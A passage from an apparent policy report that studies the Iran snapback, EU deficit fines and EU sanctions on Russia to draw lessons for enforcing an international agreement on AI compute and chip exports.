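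The Europeans have the better case on the wording. Resolution 2231 requires the notifying state to be a participant in the deal, and the Europeans, unlike the United States, had never left. It does not require that state to have kept all its own promises. Craft made much the same argument in 2020. The complaint about the dispute procedure is more serious, because the deal calls for an account of good-faith efforts to complete it. But neither the deal nor the resolution names a court or other body whose ruling on the matter would bind everyone.

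### What returned in practice

UN officials treated the European notice differently from the American one. They told all member states that the sanctions were back and restored the sanctions committee's website and blacklist. Iran's UN mission objected to this "in the strongest terms".

The law firm Covington noted in *Reimposition of UN Mandated Sanctions Against Iran* (2025) that every UN member then had to reintroduce the measures under its own laws. The EU announced on 28 September that it would restore all the measures it had lifted (EEAS's *Iran* (2025)). Britain put 121 people and organisations back on its sanctions list and added more than 70 others, according to the UK government. The United States already had broad sanctions of its own.

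The parts of the sanctions that depended on further cooperation fared much worse than the legal duty itself.

| Part of the sanctions | What it depends on | Position after the September 2026 vote |
|---|---|---|
| Legal duty on UN members | No successful vote to continue the relief | Restored in September 2025; Russia and China deny that it exists |
| National measures | Each government's own laws and officials | Restored by the EU and Britain; no duty recognised by Russia or China |
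| Sanctions committee | Agreement among Council members on who chairs it | No chair and no work |
| Panel of experts | Approval of its members and renewal of its mandate | Never appointed; mandate ended |

The Council had set up the committee in 2006 to oversee the sanctions, and the panel was to investigate violations. According to The Citizen's *UN faces contentious Iran nuclear vote ahead of General Assembly*, Russia and China declared in March 2026 that the Council could not re-establish either. They also rejected eight experts whom the UN Secretariat proposed in April, according to The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring of Iran* (2026). On 17 September 2026 they vetoed an American draft to renew the panel's mandate for a year. Eleven members voted for it, and Pakistan and Somalia abstained.

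Russia and China could not veto the return of the sanctions under the snapback, but they could veto the mandate of the people who were to monitor them when it first came up for renewal. The other members could still insist on discussing Iran, because vetoes do not apply to votes on the agenda. In March the Council voted 11 to 2 to hold a debate despite Russian and Chinese objections, but a debate cannot replace investigators. France said after the September veto that it would study other ways to enforce the sanctions. One option is a monitoring team outside the UN, like the one that a group of governments created after Russia ended the UN panel on North Korea in 2024.

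A compute agreement could close this gap by keeping its inspectorate until members vote to abolish it, and by filling vacancies from a list agreed in advance. But no treaty wording can force an unwilling government to search ships or prosecute exporters. Britain's ambassador insisted in September that the sanctions bound every UN member, and in the same speech accused Russia of helping Iran evade them and of using Iranian-designed drones in Ukraine.

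Governments divided according to their interests in Iran as well as their legal views. American sanctions had already driven most European companies out of Iran, so the three governments that gave notice had little trade left to lose. China and Russia, which refused to apply the sanctions, had the most to give up. China was the main buyer of Iran's oil, and Russia had a military partnership with Tehran that the arms embargo would have made illegal. The snapback included no compensation for either country.

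### Separating the sanctions from the war

The United States and Israel bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, two months before the European notice. The restored sanctions had only five months to take effect before a larger war began on 28 February 2026. During those months, Iran was also under American sanctions that had started in 2018.

Iran's oil exports are a poor measure of the snapback's effect, although they are the figures people most often use to judge pressure on the country. The restored UN resolutions do not ban purchases of Iranian oil, so China could have applied every one of them and kept buying. The EU did restore its own ban on Iranian crude, but European refiners had largely stopped buying in 2018 for fear of American penalties. A fall in exports before the war would therefore mostly reflect American pressure, and a fall after February 2026 could reflect damaged ports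 or dangerous shipping routes.

A better test would use goods that the UN measures do cover, such as arms and missile parts. It would compare deliveries between October 2025 and February 2026 from countries that recognise the sanctions with deliveries from countries that do not. The panel responsible for gathering such evidence never met.

The effect on Iran's nuclear programme is just as hard to establish. Inspectors have been unable to check the uranium stockpile since the bombing of June 2025, according to Business Standard's *Russia, China veto US proposal to extend UN monitoring of Iran sanctions*. Their last estimate was 440.9 kilograms enriched to as much as 60%, a short technical step from weapons grade. In December, the UN's political chief told the Security Council that there was still no agreement on the programme (DiCarlo, 2025, *USG DiCarlo briefs Security Council on Iran sanctions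 snapback*). The sanctions had been back for three months by then and had not brought Iran back into compliance. It is impossible to tell from what followed whether they made Iran's position worse or would have changed it in time.

### Did the threat work before 2018?

It may be unfair to judge the snapback only by what happened after 2025, since a threat is meant to influence behavior before anyone carries it out. The UN sanctions ended in January 2016, and even the three European governments say Iran's breaches began only in May 2019. Iran therefore kept to the main limits for more than three years, including the first year after the United States left.

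That record is consistent with successful deterrence, but Iran also had other reasons to comply, since it was receiving sanctions relief and expected foreign investment. The snapback would have taken away part of these gains, so Iran's behaviour does not show how much of its compliance was due to the threat and how much to the benefits.

After the American withdrawal in 2018, Iran lost much of its sanctions relief while still complying, so it had less to lose from a breach. In the earlier numerical example, the other four members could not deter a breach without member A. The threat is just as weak if A imposes its sanctions regardless of compliance, because a breach then adds only the other four members' penalties. By November 2020, Iran held nearly twelve times as much uranium as the deal allowed. The timing fits this explanation, although other causes also contributed, including anger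 at the American withdrawal.

In the deal, the United States promised not to reimpose the lifted sanctions while Iran complied. The only penalty for breaking that promise was Iran's right to stop complying in return. A compute agreement would face a similar problem with China, which already faces American controls on advanced chips. A threat to cut off those chips would have little effect unless the agreement first restored the supply and gave China some reason to believe the supply would last.

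### A trigger in one state's hands

Letting one state trigger sanctions prevents a defector's friends from blocking them, but it also makes mistakes and abuse more likely. Resolution 2231 requires only that the notifying state believe there has been a significant breach. The advisory board in the deal's dispute procedure can give an opinion, which nobody has to follow. If a permanent member gives notice in bad faith, it can also veto the draft that would continue the relief. (Germany, which has no veto, would need support from other Council members.)

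The number of states that can give notice matters too. Suppose that each of five members has a 2% chance of wrongly accusing a compliant state, and that their errors are independent. The chance that at least one of them does so is

1 − 0.98⁵ ≈ 9.6%,

which is above the 6.7% at which false accusations destroyed deterrence in the earlier example. If the agreement required notices from two members, the chance would fall to about 0.4%. The errors would probably not be independent in practice, since allies share intelligence, so a second notice would offer less protection than this suggests. It would also let a guilty state escape by persuading all but one of the others to stay silent.

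In Iran's case, a rule requiring at least two states to trigger the penalty would have stopped the American notice in 2020, which no other participant supported, and allowed the European one in 2025. Such a rule would work reasonably well for a coalition of thirty middle powers. In a pact between only the United States and China, there would be no second accuser, so the two would have to either let each trigger the penalty alone or give the accused a veto.

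Refusals like Russia's and China's would damage a ban on chips less than an arms embargo, provided the refusing states did not make the chips. A refusal by South Korea or the Netherlands would be much more serious, because the dispute over the notice would give that government a legal argument for continuing to sell.

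## European Union deficit rules and their fines

The European Union has tried two ways of deciding whether to fine governments that break its budget rules, with largely the same members. The rules tell governments to keep annual budget deficits below 3% of GDP and public debt below 60%. Until 2011, finance ministers had to vote for every step towards a fine. Since then, a proposed fine on a euro country stands unless ministers vote it down, much as UN sanctions on Iran returned unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. No country has paid a fine for an excessive deficit under either system, according to Fakti's *Pekanov: The EC sanction against Bulgaria is unfair*.

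### From a warning to a fine

The European Commission, the EU's executive, monitors national budgets and recommends each step. The Council of the European Union, in which ministers from the member states vote, takes the decisions. The Court of Justice of the European Communities' *Commission v Council* (2004) sets out the original procedure:

1. Ministers decide that a country has an excessive deficit and give it up to four months to act.
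2. If the country does too little, they find that it has taken no effective action.
3. They give it formal notice to make stated cuts by a deadline.
4. If it still fails to comply, they may impose sanctions, including fines.

Once ministers had found an excessive deficit, each further step needed two-thirds of the votes, weighted by country size, and the accused country could not vote.

Ministers could avoid imposing sanctions by voting down the earlier findings that sanctions depended on. They could do this even though EU leaders had invited them in 1997 "always to impose sanctions" on a country that failed to correct its deficit, and a regulation said that they "shall" do so once the conditions were met. The treaty also barred the Commission and other governments from suing a country for running an excessive deficit, so a court could not make a finding that ministers had refused to make.

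### France and Germany in 2003

By the autumn of 2003 both France and Germany were in the procedure. In October the Commission recommended that ministers find France had taken no effective action and give it notice. Euro-area ministers postponed the decision for three weeks, with only the Netherlands, Austria and Finland opposed, according to Agence Europe's *Postponement until 25 November of decision on French excessive deficit* (2003). By 25 November the Commission had recommended the same steps against Germany, and ministers voted on both countries that day. France and Germany each had a vote on the other's case. All four recommendations fell short of the required majority.

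Under the vote weights of the time, the eleven other euro countries had 60 votes on the notice to France. The notice needed 40 to pass, so any group with 21 could block it, and Germany alone had 10. The three governments that had opposed the delay had 12 votes between them and would have needed 28 more.

Ministers then put both procedures on hold and accepted the two governments' promises to bring their deficits below 3% by 2005. The Commission had also proposed 2005, so the dispute was mostly about whether France and Germany would be under a binding order, with sanctions as the next step. Theo Waigel, a former German finance minister who had helped create the pact, said the two countries had missed their targets because they thought they could get away with it (Davies 2003). The European Central Bank warned of "serious dangers" in its *Statement of the Governing Council on the ECOFIN Council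 conclusions*. But financial markets hardly reacted, and the Financial Times argued that deeper cuts would have done more harm because both economies were only beginning to recover.

The Commission sued, and in July 2004 the Court held that a failed vote is not a decision and so could not be annulled. But it annulled the deal that ministers had made instead. The rules allowed a formal pause only for a country that was complying, and ministers could not rewrite their earlier recommendations unless the Commission proposed new ones. Ministers could therefore let the procedure stall but could not replace it with a milder one. The Court did not say whether they could ever be obliged to act. Daniel Gros, who directed a Brussels think tank, told VOA that ministers still had the last word on fines.

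### Reversing the vote

During the euro debt crisis, the EU tried to remove that final say. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) No 1173/2011* (2011) applies to euro countries. Once ministers find that a country has taken no effective action, the Commission has 20 days to recommend a fine of 0.2% of GDP. Under reverse majority voting, the fine takes effect unless a qualified majority of ministers rejects it within ten days.

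The 2003 numbers show how much the reversal matters, although it did not exist then and the EU now counts both states and population. With 60 votes and a two-thirds requirement, the results would be:

| Votes for the penalty | Votes against | Ordinary vote | Reverse vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 to 60 | 0 to 20 | Penalty adopted | Penalty stands |
| 21 to 39 | 21 to 39 | Penalty fails | Penalty stands |
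| 0 to 20 | 40 to 60 | Penalty fails | Penalty rejected |

Under the reverse rule, the Netherlands, Austria and Finland would have needed only 9 more votes to save a penalty, instead of 28 to impose one. A minister who does not want to offend Germany can abstain under either rule, but an abstention helps Germany under the ordinary rule and the Commission under the reverse rule.

Under the regulation, a fine can also follow directly from the finding that a country has taken no effective action, so it no longer depends on the third step. Ministers still make that finding by an ordinary vote. In a separate 2012 treaty, the euro countries promised to support the Commission at the earlier steps too, unless a qualified majority of them disagreed. But ministers still have to cast those votes, and they can vote only on what the Commission recommends.

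### Spain, Portugal and France

The new rule had its first real test in July 2016, when ministers found that Spain and Portugal had not taken effective action. A fine of 0.2% of GDP would have cost Spain about €2 billion. But the regulation lets the Commission recommend a smaller fine, or none, in exceptional economic circumstances or after a reasoned request from the government. It recommended cancelling both fines, and ministers accepted. Antena 3's *Premieră în Uniunea Europeană*, a Romanian report based on Politico, says this was the only time before 2026 that the EU came close to imposing a fine under the deficit rules.

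Reverse voting was designed to protect penalties, but it did not help ministers who wanted a fine in this case. The Commission had recommended leniency, and they needed a qualified majority to change its recommendation.

France avoided the fining stage because ministers kept extending its deadline, and a country with a new deadline has not yet missed it. Ministers opened a procedure against France in 2009 with a deadline of 2012. On the Commission's recommendation, they moved the deadline to 2013, then to 2015 and finally to 2017, and they closed the procedure only in 2018. EUobserver's *EU Commission to slash fines on member states breaking fiscal rules* attributes the absence of sanctions partly to fears that they would turn public opinion against the EU. Jean-Claude Juncker, the Commission's president at the time, said in 2016 that the Commission gave France leeway because it was France.

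These cases suggest that the 2011 reform moved discretion from the ministers to the Commission, which proposes the penalty. Ministers refused to take the next step when the Commission pressed for it in 2003, but in 2016 the Commission itself dropped the fine after ministers had made the finding. The evidence is thin because only two countries have reached the stage where the reverse vote applies. The Commission may also have been lenient because it expected ministers to resist, in which case ministers kept much of their influence without having to vote. It also had some of this discretion before 2011, since ministers could never act without its recommendation.

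### The fines that countries did pay

The EU has fined members for false statistics. Under the 2011 regulation, the Commission can investigate a government that intentionally or through serious negligence misreports its deficit or debt, and the Council of ministers can then fine it up to 0.2% of GDP. The Council fined Spain about €19 million in 2015 over unreported health spending in Valencia, and fined Austria in 2018 over accounts in Salzburg.

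Reverse voting does not apply to fines for incorrect accounts, so the only fines under the regulation came through its less automatic procedure. The Court of Justice can also review each fine and change the amount. The penalties were small, and neither government could blame a recession for incorrect accounts. Under a compute agreement, it might likewise be easier to punish a false chip inventory than an excessive training run, as Baker and colleagues' suggestion about uncooperative states implies. But a fine of €19 million would not deter a government that wanted to hide a valuable AI project.

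### Smaller fines and the Bulgarian case

A 2024 reform replaced the large single fine with smaller repeated ones of up to 0.05% of GDP every six months until the country takes effective action, according to Parltrack's *Excessive deficit procedure*. An amendment to the 2011 regulation lowers the ceiling for euro countries to 0.02%, a tenth of the original fine. Valdis Dombrovskis, the economy commissioner, said massive fines were meant to deter countries from breaking the rules but had also discouraged enforcement, Antena 3 reports.

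Bulgaria, which adopted the euro in January 2026, may be the first country to pay a fine. Ministers opened a procedure against it in July, when its deficit for the year was heading for 4.1% of GDP, and capped its net expenditure growth at 4.2%. In November the Commission forecast expenditure growth of 10.7% and a deficit of 5%, and recommended that ministers find Bulgaria had not taken effective action, according to Fakti's *EC requests a sanction of up to €25 million for Bulgaria* (2026). Ministers are due to vote on 11 December. If they agree, the Commission will have until the end of the month to recommend a fine. Stefan Belchev, a member of the ruling party, told Bulgaria's parliament that the amended regulation would take effect only in the second half of December and that a fine could not be discussed before early 2027, according to BNT, the country's public broadcaster.

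The Commission puts Bulgaria's excess spending at 2.3% of GDP, which is 115 times the proposed fine of about €25 million, or 0.02% of GDP. A government that compared only these two figures would keep spending. It would have more reason to worry about EU funds, because the Council's finding could also allow the EU to suspend some payments. Hungary faces the same finding and the same risk to its funds, but no fine, because it does not use the euro.

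Atanas Pekanov, Bulgaria's deputy prime minister, called the sanction unfair and compared his country's debt of 30% of GDP with France's, which he put at 130%. According to Agence Europe's *European Commission grants limited fiscal flexibility to EU countries*, the Commission had decided in June not to take the next step against France, although it saw a risk that French spending would grow by 1.4% in 2026 instead of the agreed 1.2%. That overshoot is much smaller than Bulgaria's, so applying the spending rule consistently could justify treating the two countries differently. Still, the first country fined would be a small newcomer, after larger members had avoided fines for more than twenty years.

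### Did the rules restrain budgets anyway?

Supporters of the rules can point to countries that corrected their deficits without a fine. In 2011, 24 of the EU's 27 members were in the procedure, and by mid-2019 none were. In its *2026 spring semester package presents roadmap advancing economic resilience and social cohesion* (2026), the European Commission recommended closing Malta's case and judged that the other nine countries then in the procedure had taken effective action. Italy could leave the procedure in 2027 if its final figures confirm that it has corrected its deficit, according to Yeni Şafak's *EU warns 11 states on spending rules, seeks escalation for Bulgaria, Hungary*. Even Bulgaria, which has not been fined, has drafted a 2027 budget with a smaller deficit.

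These results could mean that the system works through deadlines, publicity and the risk of losing EU money. They could also reflect an economic recovery, which raises tax revenue whatever the rules require. Nobody can tell from the number of closed cases how large the deficits would have been without the procedure.

A finding of effective action is also a weaker result than a deficit below 3%. Romania has been in the procedure since April 2020. In June 2025 the Commission recommended a finding that Romania had not taken effective action, in its *Recommendation for a Council Decision* (2025), but by November it had put all nine open procedures on hold. The Commission judges countries mainly by how fast their spending grows, and 19 members have activated a clause that temporarily lets them spend more on defence. The Commission, which has discretion over penalties, therefore also produces much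 of the evidence that the rules are working. The rules probably restrained some governments, but their record is poor evidence that the threat of a fine was the reason.

### Deficits and training runs

A fine takes money from a government that already borrows too much, so it makes the original problem worse. This gave ministers a good reason to be lenient with Spain. They would not have the same reason with a state that broke a compute limit, because a ban on chip sales makes further forbidden training harder.

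Imposing sanctions costs EU members less than it would cost some members of a compute coalition. EU fines go to the euro area's rescue fund, so the other members gain a little by punishing, whereas South Korea or the Netherlands would lose exports by joining a chip ban. EU governments hesitated even though punishment cost them almost nothing directly, which is discouraging for a coalition whose exposed members would lose far more. However, part of the hesitation may have come from fear of being punished next, because almost any government can run an excessive deficit. Few countries can train a frontier model, so most members of a compute agreement would have less reason to protect themselves by going easy on a defector.

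EU members also share a court whose rulings they generally obey, and the euro countries share a currency that is very hard to leave. Most EU votes on deficits need only a qualified majority, whereas foreign policy usually requires unanimity. The United States and China share no comparable court, and either could leave a compute agreement if it disliked a ruling. The EU procedure is also slow. Bulgaria's case will have taken five months to reach the December vote, while the training run in the earlier example lasts 12 days.

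A compute agreement is likely to shift discretion to its inspectors, as the EU rules shifted it to the Commission, because somebody has to decide what a cluster of chips was doing. If a penalty follows automatically from the inspectors' report, a powerful defector will press them to delay the report or call the run borderline. An agreement could require them to publish their measurements by a fixed date and deny them any power to waive the penalty, but they could then do little for a state that had exceeded the limit by accident.

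## European Union sanctions on Russia and the six-monthly vote

Unlike the EU's deficit fines, its sanctions on Russia lapse unless every member government agrees to extend them. Until 2026, the main ones came up for renewal every six months. The EU introduced economic sanctions in July 2014, after Russia annexed Crimea and supported an armed revolt in eastern Ukraine, and expanded them greatly after the full-scale invasion of February 2022. No treaty obliged EU members to impose or renew sanctions over an attack on Ukraine, which belonged to neither the EU nor NATO.

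### How the sanctions start and lapse

EU sanctions usually consist of two legal acts: a foreign-policy decision, which must be unanimous, and a regulation that turns the decision's economic measures into directly binding law. The Council of ministers adopts both at the same time, according to EEAS's *The adoption of EU sanctions*. Verfassungsblog's *EU Sanctions and the Mirage of Unanimity* (2025) argues that this practice makes a single veto more powerful. The treaties allow a qualified majority to pass the regulation, so governments could agree unanimously on the general policy and settle the details by majority. Because they handle everything together, one government can hold up a whole package over a single name on the sanctions list.

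Once the Council has acted, every member has to apply the sanctions. National authorities detect and penalise violations, as the law firm Abreu Advogados notes in *What kind of sanctions are there?*. A reluctant government can therefore still weaken a sanction by enforcing it slowly.

EU measures that carry out UN sanctions have no end date, according to the Council of the European Union, but the EU's own sanctions on Russia expire unless renewed. Before 2026, the economic sanctions came up for renewal by the end of January and July, and the list of sanctioned people and companies by mid-March and mid-September. Any of the 27 governments therefore had four chances a year to end one or the other. The short terms probably made it easier for hesitant governments to agree in 2014, because none had to commit for long.

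### Oil, gas and the pipeline exemption

Members differed widely in how much they depended on Russian energy. In 2021 Russia supplied about 45% of the EU's gas imports and a quarter of its oil imports. Germany bought roughly 55% of its gas and 35% of its oil from Russia. Slovakia got nearly all its crude oil and about 85% of its gas from Russia, and Hungary got about 60% of its crude and more than three-quarters of its gas. Spain, which had terminals for liquefied gas and a pipeline from Algeria, relied on Russia for only about a tenth of its gas.

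In early May 2022 the European Commission proposed a ban on all Russian oil. Hungary, Slovakia and Czechia objected because they have no coast and their refineries depended on the Druzhba pipeline from Russia. On 30 May EU leaders agreed to exempt crude that arrived by pipeline, and the Council adopted the ban on 3 June. Hungary also used its veto to keep Patriarch Kirill, the head of the Russian Orthodox Church, off the sanctions list. The ban on seaborne crude took effect on 5 December, 284 days after the invasion. The League of Nations' trade bans on Italy began 46 days after the invasion of Ethiopia, but they did not cover oil.

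The exemption for pipeline oil looked small at first. About two-thirds of the EU's Russian oil came by sea, and Germany and Poland promised to give up their pipeline deliveries too, which left only about a tenth of the earlier imports outside the ban. But the exemption had no end date, and four years later EEAS's *Russia’s war of aggression against Ukraine* (2026) still describes the ban as one on "seaborne crude oil". Russian crude became cheaper than other oil after the embargo, so refineries that could still buy it had a good reason to. Hungary ended up buying a larger share of its crude from Russia than before the war. A compute agreement that exempted some exports of memory chips, for example, would need an end date for the exemption, or the exempt supplier might become more dependent on the defector.

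Russian pipeline gas was too important to several members for the EU to ban it in 2022, and Russia cut off most deliveries that year. In January 2026, the EU restricted Russian gas through a regulation, an ordinary law that a majority could pass. Hungary has asked the EU's Court of Justice to annul the regulation, according to Kommersant's *Необъяснимые заморозки* ("Inexplicable freezes", 2026).

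Energy dependence does not fully explain how governments voted. *Council Regulation (EU) 2025/2600* (2025) cites a Commission analysis which found that, because of the war, growth in 2022–2023 was 1.4 to 1.8 percentage points lower in members bordering the countries at war than in the EU on average. These members include Latvia, one of the firmest supporters of sanctions, as well as Hungary and Slovakia, the two most frequent objectors. Latvia borders Russia and fears being attacked next much more than Hungary and Slovakia do. In the earlier numerical example, such fear would raise a member's gain from joining the sanctions, possibly enough to outweigh a high cost.

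### What a vote is worth

The Jacques Delors Institute (2025), a French think tank, says every renewal since 2022 has led to a confrontation with Hungary. Hungary got three people removed from the sanctions list in early 2025. That September, Hungary and Slovakia asked for more removals, and the talks ended just before the deadline. Kyiv Independent's *EU renews Russia sanctions despite pushback from Hungary, Slovakia* reports that no one was removed from the list for political reasons, but that governments also rejected a Danish proposal to vote once a year instead of twice.

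A change of government in Hungary made longer sanctions renewals possible. In June 2026 EU leaders extended the economic sanctions by twelve months for the first time, according to Tageblatt's *EU verlängert Russland-Sanktionen erstmals um zwölf Monate* (2026). But Slovakia could still veto renewal of the list of sanctioned people and companies. It blocked a one-year extension of that list on 2 and 9 September, and demanded a six-month term and that several names be removed, according to Censor.NET's *European Union fails to extend sanctions against Russia for one year* (2026).

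Two wealthier members then made their own demands. France wanted the EU to take Alisher Usmanov, a Russian-Uzbek businessman with close ties to Azerbaijan's government, off the sanctions list to secure the release of French citizens detained in Azerbaijan. Luxembourg asked the EU to remove Mikhail Fridman, a banker who was suing Luxembourg for nearly €15 billion, according to Eunews' *EU agreement on sanctions against Moscow, but two oligarchs are excluded* (2026). On 22 September, a week after the original deadline, governments agreed to drop both men and extend the remaining listings for three years.

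Latvia held out longest against the removals but abstained so that the deal could pass, and decided to impose national sanctions on the two men. Its prime minister, Andris Kulbergs, called this a choice "between a bad and a much worse one" in Babel's *EU to extend personal sanctions against Russia for three years* (2026).

Few names were removed, and about 3,000 people and organisations remain on the list. But France's dispute was with Azerbaijan and Luxembourg's was a lawsuit over money, so neither concerned whether the two men deserved to be listed. Fridman's suit also shows a risk for a compute coalition, because a sanctioned developer could likewise sue the smallest member for more than it could afford to pay.

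The longer terms make such bargaining less frequent. Over three years, the old timetable required twelve unanimous votes on the economic sanctions and the listings together. The new one will require four, if members keep to it. The September concessions secured a partial promise, which the coalition had failed to agree on a year earlier. The promise also limits governments that might later want to ease the pressure, because lifting the sanctions early would require unanimity too. Latvia could block an offer of relief to Russia that the other 26 members supported.

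### Belgium and the frozen reserves

In 2022 the EU froze assets, now worth about €210 billion, that Russia's central bank held in member countries. Most are in Belgium at Euroclear, a company that holds securities for banks and governments. Hungary and Slovakia could have released this money by refusing to renew the sanctions.

Belgium also had an unusual kind of exposure. It had to answer for a risk to one company, while all members shared the benefit of the freeze. In its report of October 2026, Euroclear put its direct costs from the sanctions and Russian countermeasures at €233 million for the year so far, and its lost business income at €27 million, according to Kyiv Independent's *Russia's legal siege over assets continues* (2026). Over the same period, investing the frozen money brought in €3.6 billion, so the costs came to

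(233 + 27) ÷ 3,600 ≈ 7%

of the income. Most of that income goes to the EU to support Ukraine, and Euroclear has paid over €8 billion since July 2024. Few sanctions cover their own costs in this way. A ban on chip sales certainly would not.

The larger danger for Belgium is a claim for the assets themselves. Ta Nea's *Δικαστήριο της Μόσχας δικαίωσε την Κεντρική Τράπεζα της Ρωσίας* (2026) reports that in May 2026 a Moscow court upheld the Russian central bank's demand that Euroclear pay it 18.2 trillion roubles (about $249 billion). EU law forbids European courts from enforcing such a judgment, but it cannot protect Euroclear's property in Russia.

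### Removing the veto

On 12 December 2025 the Council took the frozen reserves out of the six-monthly cycle. Regulation 2025/2600 forbids any transfer of the assets back to Russia's central bank. Its legal basis is Article 122 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which lets a qualified majority adopt measures "appropriate to the economic situation". Hungary and Slovakia voted against the regulation, according to Magyar Hírlap's *Brüsszel bekeményít* (2025), but could not block it.

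The Council had to present the freeze as protection for Europe's economy rather than a penalty for Russia. It argued that Russia would spend the money on the war and on sabotage, drone flights and cyberattacks in Europe, and that this would slow growth and force governments to spend more. The freeze is to end when Russia has stopped the war, paid Ukraine enough for reconstruction to proceed without economic harm to the EU, and no longer poses a serious risk to the EU's economy. The Commission must review the measure every year, with the first review due by 31 December 2026.

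If these conditions are met, the Council still has to amend the regulation, which requires a proposal from the Commission and a qualified majority, as Kreilinger (2025) explains in *Article 122 TFEU*. One hostile government could previously end the freeze, but now a large minority in the Council can keep it in place. The table compares the three main parts of the sanctions.

| Measure | Before the change | Since the change |
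|---|---|---|
| Economic sanctions | Unanimous renewal every six months | Unanimous renewal after twelve months; current term ends 31 July 2027 |
| List of people and companies | Unanimous renewal every six months | Unanimous renewal after three years; current term ends 22 September 2029 |
| Freeze on central bank assets | Unanimous renewal every six months | No expiry date; a qualified majority can end it on a Commission proposal |

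Supporters hoped the open-ended freeze would persuade Belgium to back a loan to Ukraine based on the assets, according to NV's *EU freezes Russian central bank assets indefinitely* (2025). If Hungary had released the money after the EU lent against it, somebody would have had to repay Russia. Belgium voted for the freeze but still opposed the loan. Belgium, Italy, Bulgaria and Malta also reportedly recorded a statement that the use of Article 122 should not become a precedent for avoiding unanimity in foreign policy. EU leaders failed to agree on the asset-based plan that month and settled on a different loan, of €90 billion.

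Member states' unequal exposure to the risk therefore still shaped the measure after the veto had gone. Other governments could outvote Hungary on keeping the assets frozen, but they were reluctant to impose a potentially ruinous liability on Belgium, where the assets were held. At a European Parliament hearing in November 2026, Euroclear's managing director, Edwin De Pauw, said no proposal yet explained how member states would absorb the risk to financial institutions, according to Kyiv Independent's *'No viable suggestions' on Russian assets yet, Belgium's Euroclear tells European Parliament* (2026). The day before, the Commission had proposed lending Ukraine another €45 billion in 2027. Senior officials still described using the assets as the least desired option.

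### The case against the freeze

In March 2026, Hungary's previous government asked the Court of Justice to annul the regulation. According to Kommersant, the government argued that there was no sudden economic crisis, that the freeze has no time limit although Article 122 requires one, and that the Council should have used the normal sanctions procedure. Hungary's new government could withdraw that case, but Russia's central bank has brought a separate one in the EU's General Court.

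Some legal scholars with no sympathy for Russia's position share part of the objection. Verfassungsblog's *From Security to Economics* (2025) argues that the freeze is still mainly foreign policy and that the Council exceeded its powers by using an economic article. The argument has some force, since two of the three conditions for ending the freeze concern the war and reparations. But the regulation lists real economic damage, including the more than €365 billion that governments spent between 2022 and 2024 to soften high energy prices.

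In September 2026 the EU's courts dismissed an older Hungarian case about using income from the assets for military aid. They found that the decision was a strategic foreign policy choice, which they mostly cannot review, according to Censor.NET's *EU Court has dismissed claim by previous Hungarian government* (2026). That ruling does not settle the dispute over the freeze. The Council based the freeze on an economic article, which avoided the national veto but made the decision easier for judges to review. A compute coalition that found a similar way around a reluctant member would face the same trade-off if it had a court.

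Annulment would probably not release the money at once, because the economic sanctions also immobilise the central bank's reserves and run until July 2027. But it would restore every member's veto.

### Endurance and leakage

The best evidence for leaving sanctions optional is that the coalition has lasted. Governments renewed the economic sanctions all 23 times they came up for renewal between July 2015 and July 2026, and adopted twenty new packages after the 2022 invasion. Hungary repeatedly threatened to end the sanctions but always accepted something less.

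Even so, 23 successes are not many. If every vote had carried a 12% chance of failure, independently of the others, the coalition would still have had about a one-in-twenty chance of such a run:

0.88²³ ≈ 0.05.

The December 2025 regulation suggests that most governments no longer wanted to risk €210 billion in frozen Russian assets on a vote every six months. They kept the vote for sanctions they could tolerate losing for a few weeks, but ended it for the asset freeze because Russia could have withdrawn the money in a day if the freeze had lapsed.

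Trade through other countries has weakened the sanctions, though less than the most dramatic figures suggest. EU exports to Russia fell from about €89 billion in 2021 to €38 billion in 2023. Over the same period, exports to Kyrgyzstan, which belongs to a customs union with Russia, rose from less than €0.3 billion to about €2.7 billion. If traders sent the entire increase on to Russia, this route replaced

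2.4 ÷ 51 ≈ 5%

of the lost trade. The estimate leaves out other routes, such as those through Kazakhstan, Armenia and Turkey, as well as goods that never reached the country on their customs papers. It also counts any extra goods that people in Kyrgyzstan bought for themselves. Comparing sanctioned with unsanctioned products would give a better test, because ordinary growth in demand should raise both.

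A shipment's value is a poor guide to its military importance, since a few million euros' worth of chips can keep a missile factory running. The Jacques Delors Institute argues that even successful evasion adds high costs, lengthens delivery times and limits quantities. These burdens matter in a long war but would matter less to an AI developer that needed one more shipment to finish a cluster.

Russia also found new buyers for its oil. India had bought very little Russian crude before the invasion, but by 2023 Russia supplied more than a third of India's oil imports, usually at a discount. The European embargo therefore changed who bought the oil and at what price more than it reduced the amount sold. Better compliance within the EU could not have prevented this, because India had never joined the sanctions.

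### If members had promised before 2014

Suppose that in 2013 EU members had negotiated a treaty to stop buying Russian oil and gas if Russia seized a neighbour's territory. Poland would probably have signed. The Baltic states got almost all their gas from Russia, but they might have signed too, because they feared Russia more than a gas shortage. Germany would almost certainly have refused. Its industry relied on cheap Russian gas, and it had welcomed a new gas pipeline under the Baltic Sea only two years earlier. Hungary, which was about to agree to a Russian-built expansion of its nuclear power station, would also have been unlikely to sign.

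A treaty would have threatened Russia with only a modest loss if Germany had stayed out, and getting Germany to join would probably have required exemptions that protected most of the gas trade. A promise that members could have agreed on therefore seems unlikely to have deterred the annexation of Crimea.

The promise might have done more by changing what members built. A government that expects to lose its main gas supplier when a set condition is met has a reason to pay for terminals and storage in advance. Lithuania opened a floating terminal for liquefied gas in 2014, mainly because it distrusted Russia, and could then buy from elsewhere. Germany had no such terminal until December 2022. Its dependence on Russian gas increased after 2014, while it voted every six months to renew sanctions that did not cover gas. A binding promise would have made that policy look much riskier to German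 companies and their banks, but only if they believed Germany would keep it. Hungary's oil purchases after 2022 suggest that governments that expect an exemption do not prepare for an embargo.

Russia could also have prepared for a promised sanction. In February 2022 its central bank still held some $300 billion where Western governments could freeze it, presumably because it did not expect them to do that to such a large economy. If a treaty had listed this penalty in 2013, the bank would have had years to move the money. The EU's most valuable sanction may therefore have depended on nobody having promised it. This kind of surprise works only once, however, because other central banks now know that the EU can freeze their reserves too.

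## Plans for joint retaliation against economic coercion

A government that joins sanctions risks retaliation, and a small country usually cannot respond in kind. Several proposals would therefore commit states to respond jointly to economic coercion, in which a larger power uses trade or investment to change one member's policy. No such commitment is in force. The EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument, a procedure for choosing a joint response, has existed since 2023 but had not been used by December 2026. A compute agreement would need to address the same problem, because a defector could retaliate specifically against the Netherlands or South Korea for cutting off its supplies.

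### Why small states gain little from the WTO

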